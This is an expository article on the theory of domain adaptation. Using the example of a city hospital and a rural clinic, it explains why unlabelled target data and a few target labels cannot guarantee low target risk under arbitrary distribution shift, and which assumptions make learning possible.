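# Learning under arbitrary distribution shift: why a few target labels cannot guarantee low target risk, and which assumptions make it possible

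## The problem and its terms

Learning under distribution shift means training a predictor on data from one population and using it on another. For example, a developer might train a diagnostic model on records from a large city hospital, where almost every record has a confirmed diagnosis, and a rural clinic might then want to use it. The clinic has thousands of its own records but confirmed diagnoses for only a few dozen patients. Its patients may be older, seek care later in an illness or have different diseases, so the model's error rate at the city hospital does not determine its error rate at the clinic.

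Real hospitals are in much the same position. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a model that predicts unplanned readmission at one urban academic centre and two smaller hospitals in mostly rural parts of Middle Tennessee. They wanted only to recalibrate it, that is, to correct its predicted probabilities by fitting two numbers to local outcomes. By a published sample-size guideline, the smaller hospitals needed 16,461 and 15,299 records but had 3,187 and 905. Pooling data from all three hospitals helped little, because the urban centre supplied between 88 and 97 per cent of the pool and the correction was close to the one fitted on that centre alone. The guideline is a standard of precision rather than a hard minimum. Fitting on the available local records did bring the predictions closer to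 the ideal, but the results varied more.

### Samples, predictors and risk

A distribution assigns a probability to every combination of an input x and a label y. In the hospital case, x is a patient's record (age, symptoms, blood tests, an X-ray) and y is the diagnosis, so "one patient in 200 is over 70, has a fever and has pneumonia" is a statement about a distribution. The plentiful labelled training data come from the source distribution, P, which here covers patients at the city hospital. People will use and judge the predictor on the target distribution, Q, which here covers patients at the clinic.

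A labelled sample is a list of pairs (x, y) drawn independently from one distribution, such as the records of forty clinic patients with confirmed diagnoses. An unlabelled sample contains only the inputs, such as 5,000 clinic records with the diagnosis left blank.

A predictor h is a function that guesses a label from an input, for example "pneumonia if the level of a certain blood protein is above 100". A loss measures how bad each guess is. For diagnoses, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a numerical label, such as days in hospital, the squared loss is more natural. Predicting five days for a patient who stays three then gives a loss of 4. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss under a distribution, written R_P(h) for the source and R_Q(h) for the target. If h misdiagnoses 8 in 100 clinic patients in the long run, its target risk is 0.08, whatever its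 source risk.

The hypothesis class H is the set of predictors with whose best member the learner has to compete. One example is the set of all rules "pneumonia if the protein is above t", with one rule for each cut-off t. The learner may return a predictor from outside H, since the class serves only as a benchmark. Excess risk is the gap to that benchmark:

E_Q(h) = R_Q(h) − (the lowest R_Q(h′) over all h′ in H).

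If the best cut-off at the clinic errs on 5 patients in 100, the predictor with target risk 0.08 has target excess risk 0.03. A predictor with small excess risk can still have high risk, because even the best rule in the class may err often.

The last term measures how flexible the class is. The VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The cut-off rules have d = 1. A single patient can fall on either side of a cut-off, but if two patients have different protein levels, no rule can call the one with the lower level ill and the other healthy. Straight lines that divide a plane into "ill" and "healthy" have d = 3. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard counterexample,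 a family of sine curves with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

### The guarantee without shift

When P and Q are the same, learning theory establishes how many labels are enough. If some member of H labels every case correctly (the noise-free or "realizable" case), about d/ε labelled examples suffice for excess risk ε. Otherwise, the number rises to about d/ε². Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, gives the full bounds as (d + log(1/δ))/ε and (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where δ is the probability that an unlucky sample leaves the learner with excess risk above ε. No algorithm can improve on either bound by more than a constant factor over all distributions.

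Noise raises the number of examples needed from about 1/ε to about 1/ε² because the learner can no longer discard a predictor after one mistake. Without noise, a predictor with risk above ε gets through n examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is already small when n is a few times 1/ε. With noise, even the best predictor makes mistakes, and the learner has to distinguish an error rate of, say, 0.20 from one of 0.20 + ε. An error rate measured on n examples fluctuates by roughly 1/√n, so n has to reach about 1/ε².

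With d = 10 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants, the formulas give 200 labels in the noise-free case and 4,000 in the noisy one. The clinic could collect 200 labels in a modest chart review, but 4,000 would take a research programme. With 40 labels, the bound on excess risk is about 0.25 without noise and about 0.5 with it, and a bound of 0.5 guarantees nothing for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

Even when labels are noise-free, so that a patient's record fully determines the diagnosis, the rule connecting them may be more complicated than any in H. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation and cites an earlier result that, for every d, there are classes of VC dimension d on which the learner still needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The faster rate therefore requires some member of H to label every case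 correctly. For linear regression with squared loss, the rate is about d/ε even with noisy labels, where d is now the number of features. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) uses that rate as the baseline to beat.

### How source and target can differ

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

q(x, y) = q(x) · q(y | x) = q(y) · q(x | y).

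The first order draws a patient's record and then a diagnosis given the record; the second draws a disease and then the record it produces. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, classify shifts by which of these factors changes and which stays the same as in the source.

Under covariate shift, q(x) differs from p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x). The clinic sees more elderly patients than the city hospital, but patients with identical records have the same chance of pneumonia in both places. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) classifies changes in scanner, imaging protocol and patient demographics as covariate shift.

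Under label shift, q(y) differs from p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y). Pneumonia is rarer at the clinic, but its signs are the same. Damke and Hüllermeier give the example of a study that recruits equal numbers of infected and healthy people to train a model for the general population, where infection is much less common.

Under conditional shift, q(y | x) differs from p(y | x), so the same record points to a different diagnosis. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray, which doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 but might have labelled COVID-19 pneumonia once the pandemic began. Many authors call this concept shift. Some, including Damke and Hüllermeier, use that name only when the input distribution stays the same, but here conditional shift also includes cases where it changes.

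Label shift also changes q(y | x). Suppose a sign on the X-ray appears in 80 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 10 per cent of those without. If 30 per cent of the city's patients have pneumonia, a patient there with the sign has it with probability 0.24/0.31, or about 77 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the clinic's patients have pneumonia, a patient there with the sign has it with probability 0.04/0.135, or about 30 per cent. Under label shift, this change follows a formula. The new q(y | x) is proportional to p(y | x) · q(y)/p(y), so one ratio per disease determines the change for every patient. A general conditional shift can change the probability of disease separately for each kind of record, with no formula relating the changes.

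Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse. Roschewitz and colleagues formally define prevalence shift, another name for label shift, as keeping the distribution of labels given the input fixed. But their method, which resamples the reference images to match a new disease rate, relies on the distribution of inputs given the label staying fixed. Damke and Hüllermeier base the choice between the two assumptions on the direction of causation. Label shift is the natural assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the label.

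"Arbitrary shift" means that none of these restrictions applies and any pair (P, Q) is allowed, including one where every sign of illness in the city is a sign of health at the clinic. Without some link between P and Q, no learner can guarantee much more than it could from the few target labels alone.

### What the learner has from the target

A learner may have no target data, as when a company has to ship the diagnostic model before it knows which clinics will buy it. Researchers call this domain generalization, and the usual aim is a predictor that performs well across a range of possible targets.

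In unsupervised domain adaptation the learner has unlabelled target data, here the clinic's thousands of records without diagnoses. Much of the theory concerns this setting. For instance, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves negative results for every algorithm that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data but no target labels.

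Supervised domain adaptation adds a few target labels, which here are the clinic's confirmed diagnoses. Theoretical work on this setting came later, and only two of the seven hardness results that Redko and colleagues tabulate allow the learner labelled target data. Those labels change what counts as success, because the clinic could now ignore the city hospital's data and train only on its own diagnoses. This is called target-only learning, and any method that uses source data has to do better. Negative transfer occurs when using source data leaves the learner with a higher target risk than target-only learning would.

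### What a minimax bound asserts

Results about what learners can guarantee usually concern the minimax excess risk over a family of pairs (P, Q), such as all pairs or all pairs related by covariate shift. A learner's worst-case risk is its highest expected target excess risk over the pairs in the family. The minimax excess risk is the lowest worst-case risk that any learner achieves.

A lower bound on that quantity means that every learner does badly on some pair (P, Q). Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) prove such a bound in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*. For any method of building a classifier from the source and target samples, the family they study contains a pair on which the classifier's target excess error exceeds a stated level with probability at least about 2 per cent. This probability does not shrink as the samples grow, so no learner can keep its target excess error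 at or below that level with 99 per cent confidence on every pair.

The bad pair may depend on the learner. The theorem does not imply that every learner fails on every pair, and that stronger claim is false. A model trained in the city does well at the clinic if the clinic's patients happen to resemble the city's. Even a learner that ignores all data and always returns the same cut-off has zero excess risk at any clinic where that cut-off is the best one, but nothing guarantees that its clinic is of that kind.

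The bad pair may also change with the sample size, a common complaint against worst-case theory. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, point out that in practice the distribution stays fixed as the data grows, and that the error on one fixed distribution can fall far faster than the worst-case rate. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, extend the analysis to noisy labels. For a finite class, the excess risk on any fixed distribution falls exponentially in the number of examples n, whereas the worst-case guarantee for classes of finite VC dimension improves only as 1/√n. But the speed of the exponential depends on the distribution, which the learner does not know. Someone at the clinic who has forty diagnoses and must decide today whether to rely on the model therefore cannot use such a result to tell how large the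 error is now.

### The question

To isolate the value of target labels, we can assume the learner has unlimited source data and unlimited unlabelled target data, so that it knows both P and the distribution of target inputs, q(x), exactly. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) makes part of this assumption, proving lower bounds that hold even for a learner that knows both input distributions. A real clinic has less information than this, so whatever is impossible for the idealized learner is impossible for the clinic too. The learner still lacks only q(y | x), and its only direct evidence about q(y | x) is n labelled examples from Q. The baseline is target-only learning, which needs about d/ε labels in the noise-free case and d/ε² in the noisy one.

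The question is how many target labels a learner needs when it is given P and q(x) in full. For a family of pairs (P, Q), this number is the smallest n for which some learner achieves target excess risk at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, on every pair in the family.

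## Why unlabelled target data cannot settle the matter

The simplest case is a learner with no target labels. The clinic has records of the city hospital's diagnosed patients and of its own undiagnosed patients. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for some sources and targets, no amount of such data guarantees a lower error than tossing a coin for each patient, even under covariate shift.

### Two worlds with the same data

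The proof compares two possible worlds. In world A every patient at the clinic has pneumonia, and in world B none does. Everything the learner can observe is the same in both worlds, namely the city's patients, their diagnoses and the records of the clinic's patients.

1. The learner receives diagnosed records from the city and undiagnosed records from the clinic. These have the same distribution in both worlds, so no data set is likelier in one than in the other.
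2. The predictor that an algorithm returns depends only on the data and perhaps on some random choices. The algorithm therefore returns any given predictor with the same probability in A as in B.
3. Whatever a predictor answers for a clinic patient, the answer is wrong in exactly one world. "Healthy" is wrong in A and "pneumonia" is wrong in B. The predictor's target risks in the two worlds therefore sum to 1.
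4. It follows that the predictor errs on at least half of the clinic's patients in A or in B.

The last step concerns a single predictor, but an algorithm may return different predictors for different data sets. Ben-David and colleagues therefore sort the possible data sets into two groups: those for which the algorithm's risk in A is at least 1/2, and the rest, for which its risk in B is above 1/2. However large the samples are, at least one group has probability 1/2 or more. In the corresponding world, there is therefore a probability of at least 1/2 that the algorithm errs on at least half of the patients.

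A very low cut-off classifies every patient as ill and a very high one classifies every patient as healthy, so in each world some cut-off makes no errors, and a learner's excess risk equals its risk. A coin toss has an expected risk of 1/2 in both worlds, and no learner can do better in the worst case, so the minimax excess risk for this pair of worlds is exactly 1/2.

The construction also partly addresses the complaint that worst-case theory uses a different bad distribution for every sample size. At each sample size the algorithm fails in A or in B, so it fails in at least one of these two fixed worlds at infinitely many sample sizes.

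If conditional shift is possible, such pairs are easy to find. The clinic's patients could have exactly the same records as the city's, with every diagnosis the same in one member of the pair and reversed in the other. Ben-David and colleagues built a pair in which covariate shift holds, which is harder.

### Interleaved points

In a clinical version of their example, a laboratory reports a blood protein in whole units from 1 to 200. The city's patients are all healthy and have the odd levels 1, 3, ..., 199, each equally often. The clinic's patients all have pneumonia and have the even levels 2, 4, ..., 200, each equally often. The hypothesis class contains the rules of the form "pneumonia if the level is above t".

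Covariate shift holds trivially, because no level occurs in both places, so a single labelling (odd levels healthy, even levels ill) is correct in both. Each place also has a perfect rule, with t = 200 in the city and t = 0 at the clinic.

The two sets of inputs are very close as well, if closeness means what it usually means in this theory. The discrepancy between P and Q is

disc(P, Q) = the largest |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)| over all h and h′ in H,

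where P(h ≠ h′) is the share of source inputs on which h and h′ disagree. Two cut-offs disagree about the patients whose levels lie between them. Odd and even levels alternate, so any such range contains at most one more level of one kind than of the other. With 100 levels in each place, the discrepancy is 0.01.

A learner that trains on the city's data nevertheless fails almost completely at the clinic. Every rule with no errors in the city has a cut-off t of 199 or more. At t = 199 the rule is right about clinic patients with level 200 and wrong about the other 99 per cent, and at t = 200 it is wrong about all of them. Finer units make the failure worse, because with n levels in each place the discrepancy falls to 1/n while any rule with no errors in the city has a target risk of at least 1 − 1/n.

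The example works because the diagnosis depends on whether the level is odd or even, which no cut-off rule can express. A stricter distance, such as total variation, would reveal the difference. Total variation is the largest difference in probability over all events, and the event "the level is even" has probability 0 in the city and 1 at the clinic. But Redko and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate this distance from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, and that it gives very loose bounds because it ignores the hypothesis class. Researchers adopted the discrepancy to avoid both problems.

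### An upper bound with three terms

The discrepancy appears in the best-known guarantee for this setting. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved the original version in 2006, and the journal account is *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). Leaving sampling error aside, the bound for every h in H is

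R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + disc(P, Q) + λ.

The last term is the joint error, the smallest value of R_P(h′) + R_Q(h′) over all predictors h′ in the class. It is small when some predictor in the class has low risk under both P and Q.

The proof takes three lines. Let h* be the predictor that attains the joint error. Then

R_Q(h) ≤ Q(h ≠ h*) + R_Q(h*)
 ≤ P(h ≠ h*) + disc(P, Q) + R_Q(h*)
 ≤ R_P(h) + R_P(h*) + disc(P, Q) + R_Q(h*).

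The first line holds because h can err on a clinic patient only if it disagrees with h* or h* errs. The second line uses the definition of discrepancy to move from the clinic to the city. The third line holds because whenever two predictors disagree about a city patient, at least one of them is wrong. The two risks of h* add up to λ.

Suppose a rule errs on 4 per cent of city patients, the discrepancy is 0.03 and the joint error is 0.05. The rule then errs on at most 12 per cent of clinic patients, the sum of these three figures. In the interleaved example with t = 200, the joint error is 0.99 because each cut-off that reduces error on one distribution increases it on the other. The bound is therefore 0 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, which equals the rule's target risk.

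The bound applies to a learner that trains on the city's data and ignores the clinic's records. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, therefore describes such results as answering "When is domain adaptation not needed?" A better algorithm might use the unlabelled records to remove one of the bound's terms.

### Neither small discrepancy nor small joint error is enough

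Ben David and colleagues rule this out with two theorems. Both allow any algorithm and any sample sizes, and both assume covariate shift. For every ε > 0, however small:

- There are a source and a set of target inputs with discrepancy at most ε such that every learner, for some labelling of the target, has a target risk of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.
- The same holds with joint error at most ε in place of discrepancy at most ε.

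The source distribution and the distribution of target inputs are fixed before anyone chooses the algorithm or the sample sizes, and only the target labels depend on those choices.

Adding a second world to the interleaved example, in which the clinic's even-level patients are all healthy, proves the first theorem. Covariate shift holds and the discrepancy is 0.01 in both worlds, and the four-step argument applies. The theorem covers any class of finite VC dimension over infinitely many inputs. The second theorem requires slightly more of the class, namely that on some set of inputs, at least three of its members label different regions positive, each nested in the next. Cut-off rules and linear classifiers both satisfy this.

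The covariate shift assumption therefore adds nothing to the worst-case guarantee. When discrepancy and joint error are both small, the upper bound gives a guarantee without the assumption, and when either is large, adding the assumption does not provide one. This is surprising because much of the practical work on adaptation takes covariate shift as its main assumption.

### Why only one of the two terms can be estimated

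The definition of discrepancy contains no labels, so the clinic can estimate it from undiagnosed records. It pools city and clinic inputs, marks each with its origin, and looks for the pair h and h′ whose disagreement about a patient best predicts that patient's origin. The estimated discrepancy is 1 minus the sum of this classifier's error rates on city patients and on clinic patients. The estimate ranges from 0, when no such classifier does better than chance and the error rates sum to 1, to 1, when one separates the two groups perfectly.

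The sampling error depends on the VC dimension of the class and not on the distributions. For cut-off rules and 5,000 records from each place, Redko and colleagues' formula implies that the true discrepancy exceeds the estimate by at most about 0.13, with 95 per cent probability. With 100,000 records from each, the margin falls to about 0.03. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) extended the definition and the estimates to other losses, so they can also be used for numerical labels. Enlarging the hypothesis class to lower the joint error can raise the discrepancy, because a richer class distinguishes more inputs.

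The joint error includes R_Q(h′), which depends on the clinic's diagnoses. In the interleaved example, the joint error is 0.99 if the clinic's patients are ill and 0 if they are healthy, because t = 200 is then perfect in both places. The observable data have the same distribution in both cases, so any estimate computed from them is off by at least 0.49 in one of the cases. Redko and colleagues call the joint error the non-estimable term and note that measuring it usually requires some target labels.

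Even with labels, computing the joint error is usually intractable for common classes such as half-spaces, according to *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), which replaces it with the distance between the source and target labelling functions. Mansour and colleagues compare the best source predictor with the best target predictor. *On $f$-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to use the error that one domain's labelling function makes in the other domain. These versions can be tighter or easier to interpret, but they all still depend on the unknown target labels. An algorithm that only makes the two sets of inputs look alike, for example by learning a matched representation, controls the discrepancy but not the term that depends on those labels.

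### Re-weighting can rescue one task and ruin its twin

A popular way to use unlabelled target data is to re-weight the source data. The learner gives more weight to city patients who resemble the clinic's and less to the rest, then trains as usual. In Mansour and colleagues' version, the learner solves a linear program to find the weights that minimize the discrepancy between the weighted city sample and the clinic sample.

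Ben David and colleagues built two tasks that test this idea. In clinical terms, suppose a measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 100 in the city. City patients with values between 5 and 15 are healthy, and the rest are ill. Every clinic patient has a value between 0 and 5. The rules are again "ill if the value is above t".

When the learner trains on the city alone, it picks t = 15. This rule misses the ill patients between 0 and 5, who make up 5 per cent of the city, while t = 0 would misclassify the 10 per cent who are healthy. After re-weighting, only city patients between 0 and 5 count, and they are all ill, so the learner picks t = 0. Which rule is better for the clinic depends on whether its patients are ill or healthy.

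| | Clinic patients all ill | Clinic patients all healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Joint error | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Target risk without re-weighting (t = 15) | 1 | 0 |
| Target risk with re-weighting (t = 0) | 0 | 1 |

Re-weighting removes every error in one task and only adds errors in the other. The learner's data are the same in both tasks, and the discrepancy and joint error differ little or not at all, so the clinic cannot use any of these to determine in advance which task it faces.

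The second task violates covariate shift, because a value of 3 means illness in the city and health at the clinic. Ben-David and colleagues repair this in the proof of their theorem by interleaving the values between 0 and 5, with the city's on the odd points of a fine grid and the clinic's on the even points. The figures in the table then change only slightly, and the pair of tasks proves that a small joint error is not enough, even under covariate shift. Reducing the 5 per cent share in the construction makes the joint error as small as desired.

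The upper bound explains the failure. Re-weighting brings the discrepancy between the weighted city sample and the clinic close to 0, but it leaves only ill patients in the weighted sample. If the clinic's patients are healthy, the joint error rises to about 1, and the bound is no better than before. Without labels, the clinic can observe that the discrepancy has fallen but can't detect the increase in joint error.

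### The objection from disjoint supports

In the interleaved constructions, the source never produces the inputs whose target labels are in doubt. A reader could reasonably object that this makes the theorems unfair. Covariate shift is supposed to let labels carry over from source to target, which is impossible for inputs the source never produces. Many authors therefore also require that every input possible under the target be possible under the source.

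Ben-David and colleagues reply that a tiny change to the examples satisfies this requirement. The city can also have even-level patients, with a total probability of one in a billion and the same diagnosis as in the clinic. The chance that a million city records contain any such patient is at most 0.001. If they contain none, the data are as uninformative as before. So in one of the worlds, the target risk is still at least 1/2 with probability at least 0.4995.

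Shared support is not enough by itself, because for any finite sample size, some weight is small enough to leave the failure almost intact. But the weight has to be chosen after the sample size. If the weight is fixed first, a learner with several billion city records will probably find an even-level patient and learn which world it is in. A learner that knows P in full doesn't need to find one, because under covariate shift with shared support it can read q(y | x) from p(y | x). The argument also doesn't apply under stronger overlap assumptions, such as a bound on the density ratio, which exclude tiny weights and are what re-weighting relies on.

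Even when the source and target overlap strongly, learning can require an impractically large number of examples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) consider sources in which every input is at least half as likely as in the target. Covariate shift holds, and the learner knows that one of two rules, "everyone is ill" or "everyone is healthy", is perfect on the target. Even so, no algorithm can guarantee a target risk of at most ε with probability 1 − δ unless the source and target samples together contain at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))|X|) examples, where |X| is the number of possible inputs.

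The following case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the city's patients are spread evenly over all possible records and the clinic's over an unknown half of them. Every record in the clinic's half has one diagnosis, and every other record has the opposite. A city diagnosis reveals something about the clinic only if the same record appears in both samples. As in the birthday problem, getting such a match takes on the order of √|X| examples. For records with 40 yes-or-no entries, |X| is about 1.1 trillion, and with ε = δ = 0.1 the bound is about 810,000 examples.

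Ben-David and Urner also found settings in which samples of nearly this size are enough and most of the sample can be unlabelled target records. Unlabelled data therefore help when the assumptions are strong enough, though a clinic with 5,000 records may not have enough of them. The objection also matters much less in practice for detailed records. Ben David and colleagues observe that when the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the source and target samples, so almost any pattern of labels in the data is consistent with covariate shift.

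### What prior knowledge changes

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that worst-case analysis gives too much importance to hard but rare problems. They assume covariate shift and a known probability distribution over problems, each consisting of source inputs, target inputs and a labelling function. They measure a learner by its average target risk over this distribution. For each target input, the optimal learner predicts the most probable label given the data.

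In the two-world construction, the data are equally likely in both worlds, so they leave this learner's initial odds unchanged, and its average risk depends only on its prior knowledge. If the worlds start out equally probable, its average risk is 1/2. If the clinic's patients are healthy with prior probability 0.99, its average risk is 0.01. The 0.99 has to come from outside the data, because the two samples don't support it over any other figure.

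Unlabelled target data can be decisive under a different prior, as an example from Dong and colleagues shows. The source inputs lie on a short vertical line segment centred at the origin, and the target inputs lie on a parallel segment to its right. A single straight line separates the two labels in both domains, and it always passes through the origin and the midpoint of the target segment. The learner can estimate that midpoint from unlabelled target points, which gives the line's slope. One labelled source point away from the origin shows which side of the line is positive. With enough unlabelled target points, the learner can label the target almost perfectly, even though the discrepancy is 1, its largest possible value.

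The example does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because its prior admits only problems in which the boundary bisects the target inputs, which links q(x) to q(y | x). If the boundary could cross the target segment at any height, locating the midpoint would give no information about the slope.

### The theorems assume no target labels

Both impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues, and the bound of Ben-David and Urner, apply only to learners without target labels. The proofs depend on this restriction. In the interleaved example, a single diagnosis from the clinic shows whether its patients are all ill or all healthy, so the learner can label them all correctly. In the paired tasks, one diagnosis shows whether re-weighting will help or harm.

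The results therefore do not cover a clinic with forty confirmed diagnoses. Ben David and colleagues leave open the question of when source data can improve on what the target labels achieve alone. Proving that it cannot help would require more than two possible targets, because the targets must remain hard to tell apart even after the learner has seen the forty diagnoses.

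## Why a few target labels are not enough under arbitrary shift

Under arbitrary shift, the correct diagnosis can vary freely from one kind of patient to the next. A vast number of possible target distributions are therefore consistent with forty confirmed diagnoses, and labelled source data may not narrow them down.

### A coin toss for every kind of record

Suppose that a patient's record consists of ten yes-or-no findings, so the number of possible records, d, is 1,024, which we round to 1,000. All d records are equally common, both in the city and at the clinic, so source and target have the same distribution of inputs. The hypothesis class contains every possible way of labelling the d records as ill or healthy, so its VC dimension is d. One member of the class makes no errors at the clinic, whichever labelling is correct there, so excess risk equals risk.

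The city's diagnoses can follow any rule. At the clinic, a separate fair coin toss for each of the d records, independent of the city's diagnoses, sets the diagnosis of every patient with that record. The learner knows P and q(x) in full and receives n randomly chosen clinic patients with their diagnoses.

1. Neither P nor q(x) depends on the coin. A learner that knows both still faces 2^d equally likely labellings of the clinic's records.
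2. The n diagnoses reveal the labels of the records that occur among them. The labels of all other records remain fair coin tosses, so any prediction for such a record is wrong with probability 1/2.
3. Each of the n patients has some other record with probability 1 − 1/d. A given record is therefore missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/d)^n.
4. Averaged over coin tosses and samples, the target risk is at least ½(1 − 1/d)^n.
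5. An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it. For every learner, there is therefore some labelling of the clinic's records on which its expected risk is at least ½(1 − 1/d)^n.

The coin is only a device for averaging. The conclusion in step 5 concerns a clinic with one fixed rule of diagnosis. For d = 1,000, the bound takes these values:

| Diagnosed clinic patients (n) | Expected error at least |
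|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 |
| about 2,300 | 0.05 |

This lower bound cannot be improved. A learner can ignore the city, memorize the n diagnoses and toss a fair coin for every other record, and its expected risk is exactly ½(1 − 1/d)^n for every labelling. Full knowledge of the city therefore does not improve the best worst-case guarantee.

The bound concerns an average over samples, but the risk is also high for most individual samples. With n = 100, at least 900 records are missing from the sample, and the number of errors on them behaves like the number of heads in 900 tosses of a fair coin, which averages 450 with a standard deviation of 15. It falls below 400 less than once in 2,000 trials. For every learner, some labelling therefore leads to a target risk of at least 0.40 with probability above 99.9 per cent.

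In the three-term bound on target risk, the discrepancy is zero here because the two input distributions are identical. The joint error is the share of records that the city and the clinic diagnose differently, typically about one half. All of the difficulty comes from this joint error, which the learner cannot estimate without target labels.

### Inventing a source

A more general argument extends the result to every hypothesis class and every loss. Suppose a method used source data to beat the best possible guarantee of target-only learning for all pairs (P, Q). A clinic without a partner hospital could then choose any distribution P, generate a million records from it on a computer, and run the method on these records and its own diagnoses. Because the method's guarantee covers all pairs, the clinic would beat the best target-only guarantee using only target labels, which is a contradiction.

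Under arbitrary shift, labelled source data do not reduce the number of target labels needed at all. Every lower bound for ordinary learning carries over, including the rates of d/ε without noise and d/ε² with noise. Unlabelled target records do not remove these bounds, because their standard proofs, like the coin-toss proof, use an input distribution that the learner may know in advance. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, found a matching threshold for a weaker goal, where a labelled target sample does not reduce the amount of source data needed until it is large enough for target-only learning.

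When all records are equally common, the number of labels needed grows only as d·ln(1/2ε), more slowly than d/ε. The d/ε rate arises when some records are much rarer than others. Suppose one common record, whose diagnosis is already known, accounts for a share 1 − 4ε of the clinic's patients, and 1,000 rare records divide the remaining 4ε equally. Most labels then fall on the common record and add no information. The expected error is at least 2ε(1 − 4ε/1,000)^n, which stays above ε until about half of the rare records have appeared among the labeled patients. For ε = 0.01, that takes about 17,300 labels, compared with about 3,900 when all records are equally common.

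*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses an information-theoretic argument to prove that the d/ε rate is a lower bound for every hypothesis class. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), Hanneke gave the first learner to match this bound up to a constant factor, in 2016.

### Choosing whom to diagnose

The clinic could choose patients by their records instead of testing them at random. If it picks 100 patients with 100 different records, it learns 100 labels and must guess the other 900, so its expected error is exactly 0.45, compared with 0.452 for random sampling. Choosing helps more at lower error rates, where many random tests repeat records that have already occurred. To reach an expected error of 0.05, the clinic must test 900 chosen patients or 2,300 random ones. The number of tests needed still grows in proportion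 to d. Waiting for each result before choosing the next patient doesn't reduce it, because the diagnosis for one record carries no information about any other.

*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) proves a general bound of this kind. In a model where the learner may ask for the label of any input, it needs at least (D − 1)/9 samples and queries, where D is the VC dimension. This bound is weak when D is small, and choosing which inputs to label can then greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If the clinic knows that a protein level above some cut-off means illness, it can find the cut-off among 1,000 levels with about ten tests, by halving the range each time.

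### Large shifts that are easy to learn

The coin-toss clinic's rule is hard to learn because its diagnoses are independent of the city's, much more than because many of them differ. Suppose instead the clinic knows that its rule is the same as the city's, except that at most one of the ten findings reverses the diagnosis when present. It does not know which finding, if any, does this, so there are 11 candidate rules, one for each finding and one for no reversal.

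If there is a twist, the city's rule is wrong for half of the clinic's patients, as in the typical coin-toss case. But each wrong candidate disagrees with the correct one on half of the records, so each diagnosis of a randomly chosen record eliminates it with probability 1/2. After ten diagnoses, the expected number of wrong candidates remaining is 10/1,024, or about 0.01, so the clinic almost certainly has the right label for all 1,024 records.

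A complete reversal is easier still, because the learner has to determine only a single sign. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) shows that the minimax risk tends to zero in a noisy version of this case.

### The limit for linear regression

For numerical labels, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026), in *Help Me Help You*, prove a bound with an extra term that measures how good the source could be. Suppose the learner fits a linear function of d features under squared loss, the labels have noise of variance σ², and n_Q of them come from the target. Let ε₀ be an upper limit on the target excess risk of the source-optimal predictor, the one with the lowest risk under P. Then for every learner, some pair (P, Q) within that limit has

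expected target excess risk ≥ c · min{dσ²/n_Q, ε₀},

where c is a fixed constant. This holds for any amount of source data.

The construction resembles the coin-toss clinic, but with lengths of stay instead of diagnoses. Patients in both places belong to the same d equally common types, and each feature marks one type. In the city, type has no effect on length of stay, so the best city predictor gives everyone the average. At the clinic, a coin toss for each type decides whether its patients stay τ days longer or τ days shorter than that average. The city's records contain no information about the d coin tosses.

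The city's best predictor is off by τ for every type, so its excess risk at the clinic is τ². Any other predictor also has excess risk of at least τ² on each type whose sign it gets wrong. The clinic has on average n_Q/d patients of each type from which to learn the sign, and noise makes their mean stay fluctuate by about √(dσ²/n_Q). Hanneke and Kpotufe set τ² to the smaller of dσ²/n_Q and ε₀, so that τ never exceeds this fluctuation. Even the best test then gets a sign wrong with probability at least 0.16, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −1. The expected excess risk is therefore at least 0.16 · min{dσ²/n_Q, ε₀}.

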